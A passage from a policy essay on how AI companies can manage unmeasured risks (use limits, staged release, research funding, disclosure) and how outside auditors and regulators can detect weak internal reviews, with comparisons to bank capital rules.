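A company can limit how a model is used without knowing how likely the harm is. It can cap the number of customers who use the model for a particular purpose, or keep it out of certain jobs. The case for such a cap is much like the case for a ceiling on mortgage holdings, which UBS lacked. However, a cap will also stop many harmless uses, and customers may go to a competitor that doesn't have one.

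Slower release helps when the harm would show up early, but a week's delay would achieve nothing for effects that take years to appear. In the shared-fault example, suppose half of all shared faults would appear in the first week, when only a tenth of customers have the new version. The limit would then prevent nine-tenths of the harm from those faults, or 45% of the total. That is worth $90 million a year on the original low estimate and $1.8 billion on the high one. If the delay costs $50 million a year, the company should accept it in either case, so it doesn't have to settle the argument about probability first.

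A company can also slow down training. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for problems in smaller ones, and it says the stricter security for its research brought "great cost and delays". The main objection is competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that this is a real problem. But they regret that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. Competition is also a much weaker objection to a staged release, which delays most customers by a week or two, than to an open-ended pause.

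Funding research is the only response that might turn an unmeasured risk into a measured one, but it is also the easiest to promise and then neglect. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals but says they are "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund suggest committing to a minimum level of staff or spending. A promise to study an omitted risk would be much easier to check if it included a budget and a deadline.

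Disclosing a risk takes little effort and lets other people protect themselves. A hospital that knows about the shared fault can keep paper copies of its prescriptions. However, disclosure may give ideas to attackers or evidence to lawyers, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Williams and Freund expect that a report that admits to unacceptable risk but still justifies release would cause much less alarm than a pause.

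For AI companies, the best substitute for the extra capital a bank holds is probably a limit on use or release that stays in place until the research is finished. The company then loses money for as long as the risk remains unmeasured, much as NatWest held extra capital until it had improved its model. The limit has to be paired with research so that there is a way to lift it. Without the limit, the research can drag on for years at little cost to the company. Where a catastrophe would be irreversible, the limit has to come before release, because adding one after the catastrophe would be too late.

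### How reviews go wrong, and how outsiders can tell

Meeting minutes rarely record commercial pressure, but it can show in whether a company raises or lowers its risk estimates. Suppose a company revises ten estimates just before a major release, and nine of them go down. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, nine or more would go down only about 1% of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a new safeguard that reduced all nine risks. An outsider should ask for the explanation and check whether estimates ever go up before a release.

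Pressure can also stop a company from admitting that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Anthropic now has less reason to stay silent, but it has also given up much of the protection the threshold provided. Any company that attaches burdensome requirements to entries in its register will face the same choice, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a risk is material.

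The easiest way to spot reviewers with little influence is to check the dates. If they finished their review after the company announced the release, they probably couldn't have changed it. Effective challenge should also lead to visible changes, such as a delayed release, a revised threshold or a risk added to the list. A reviewer who has approved 40 decisions in a row may work at an unusually careful company, but more likely has little influence. Reorganisations can also weaken reviewers. OpenAI could help settle the dispute over whether its Preparedness team still exists by naming the person now responsible for proposing new risk categories.

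Comparing two versions of a framework line by line can reveal unexplained changes. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" rather than a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the rewrite for these removals and could only guess that Anthropic now thinks the risks unlikely to be catastrophic. As of May 2026, Anthropic's web page offered marked-up comparisons for four smaller updates but none for the rewrite. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could list the dropped risks, with a sentence about each, in an afternoon.

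### Who should do the reviewing?

A company's own staff know the most and can act the fastest. They also have the most to lose from finding a new risk, and they tend to share the assumptions that led the company to miss it. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, although they came to view the new policy more favourably than they did at first.

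Outside reviewers can assess a company as a whole instead of a single model, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, though they approved which private information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it at intervals instead of waiting for a model release. Regular, company-wide reviews suit omitted risks well, because a gap in a company's framework will affect its next model too.

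Audits will soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord centres on independent audits and internal controls, and leaves the United States with self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, to adopt minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

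An auditor who checks a company only against its own standards could give a perfect score to one that tracks a single risk. Companies may also steer auditors towards particular subjects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is usually less necessary when the finding is that a framework has no threshold for some kind of harm, since anyone can already read the framework.

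Auditors would be more useful if they drew up their own list of severe risks before seeing the company's register, and then compared the two. The company would have to explain why its register left out any risk on the auditor's list. Applying the fish-counting method described earlier to the overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many risks both had missed.

But an auditor can't make a company act, as a government can. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, perhaps through national regulation. A regulator that saw every company's register could also notice when all the companies omit the same risk, or when their small contributions to a risk add up to a large one. California and the European Union already require companies to report on catastrophic or systemic risks,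 so these reports could include a register without much extra work.

Regulators can fail too. Bank supervisors missed the danger at UBS and were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, and AI changes much faster than banking. Governments also have little reason to make companies track risks that officials themselves might cause, such as the use of AI to stay in power or spy on opponents, and might prefer that nobody tracked them. For these risks in particular, the auditor should be free to publish its list of omissions without permission from the company or the government.
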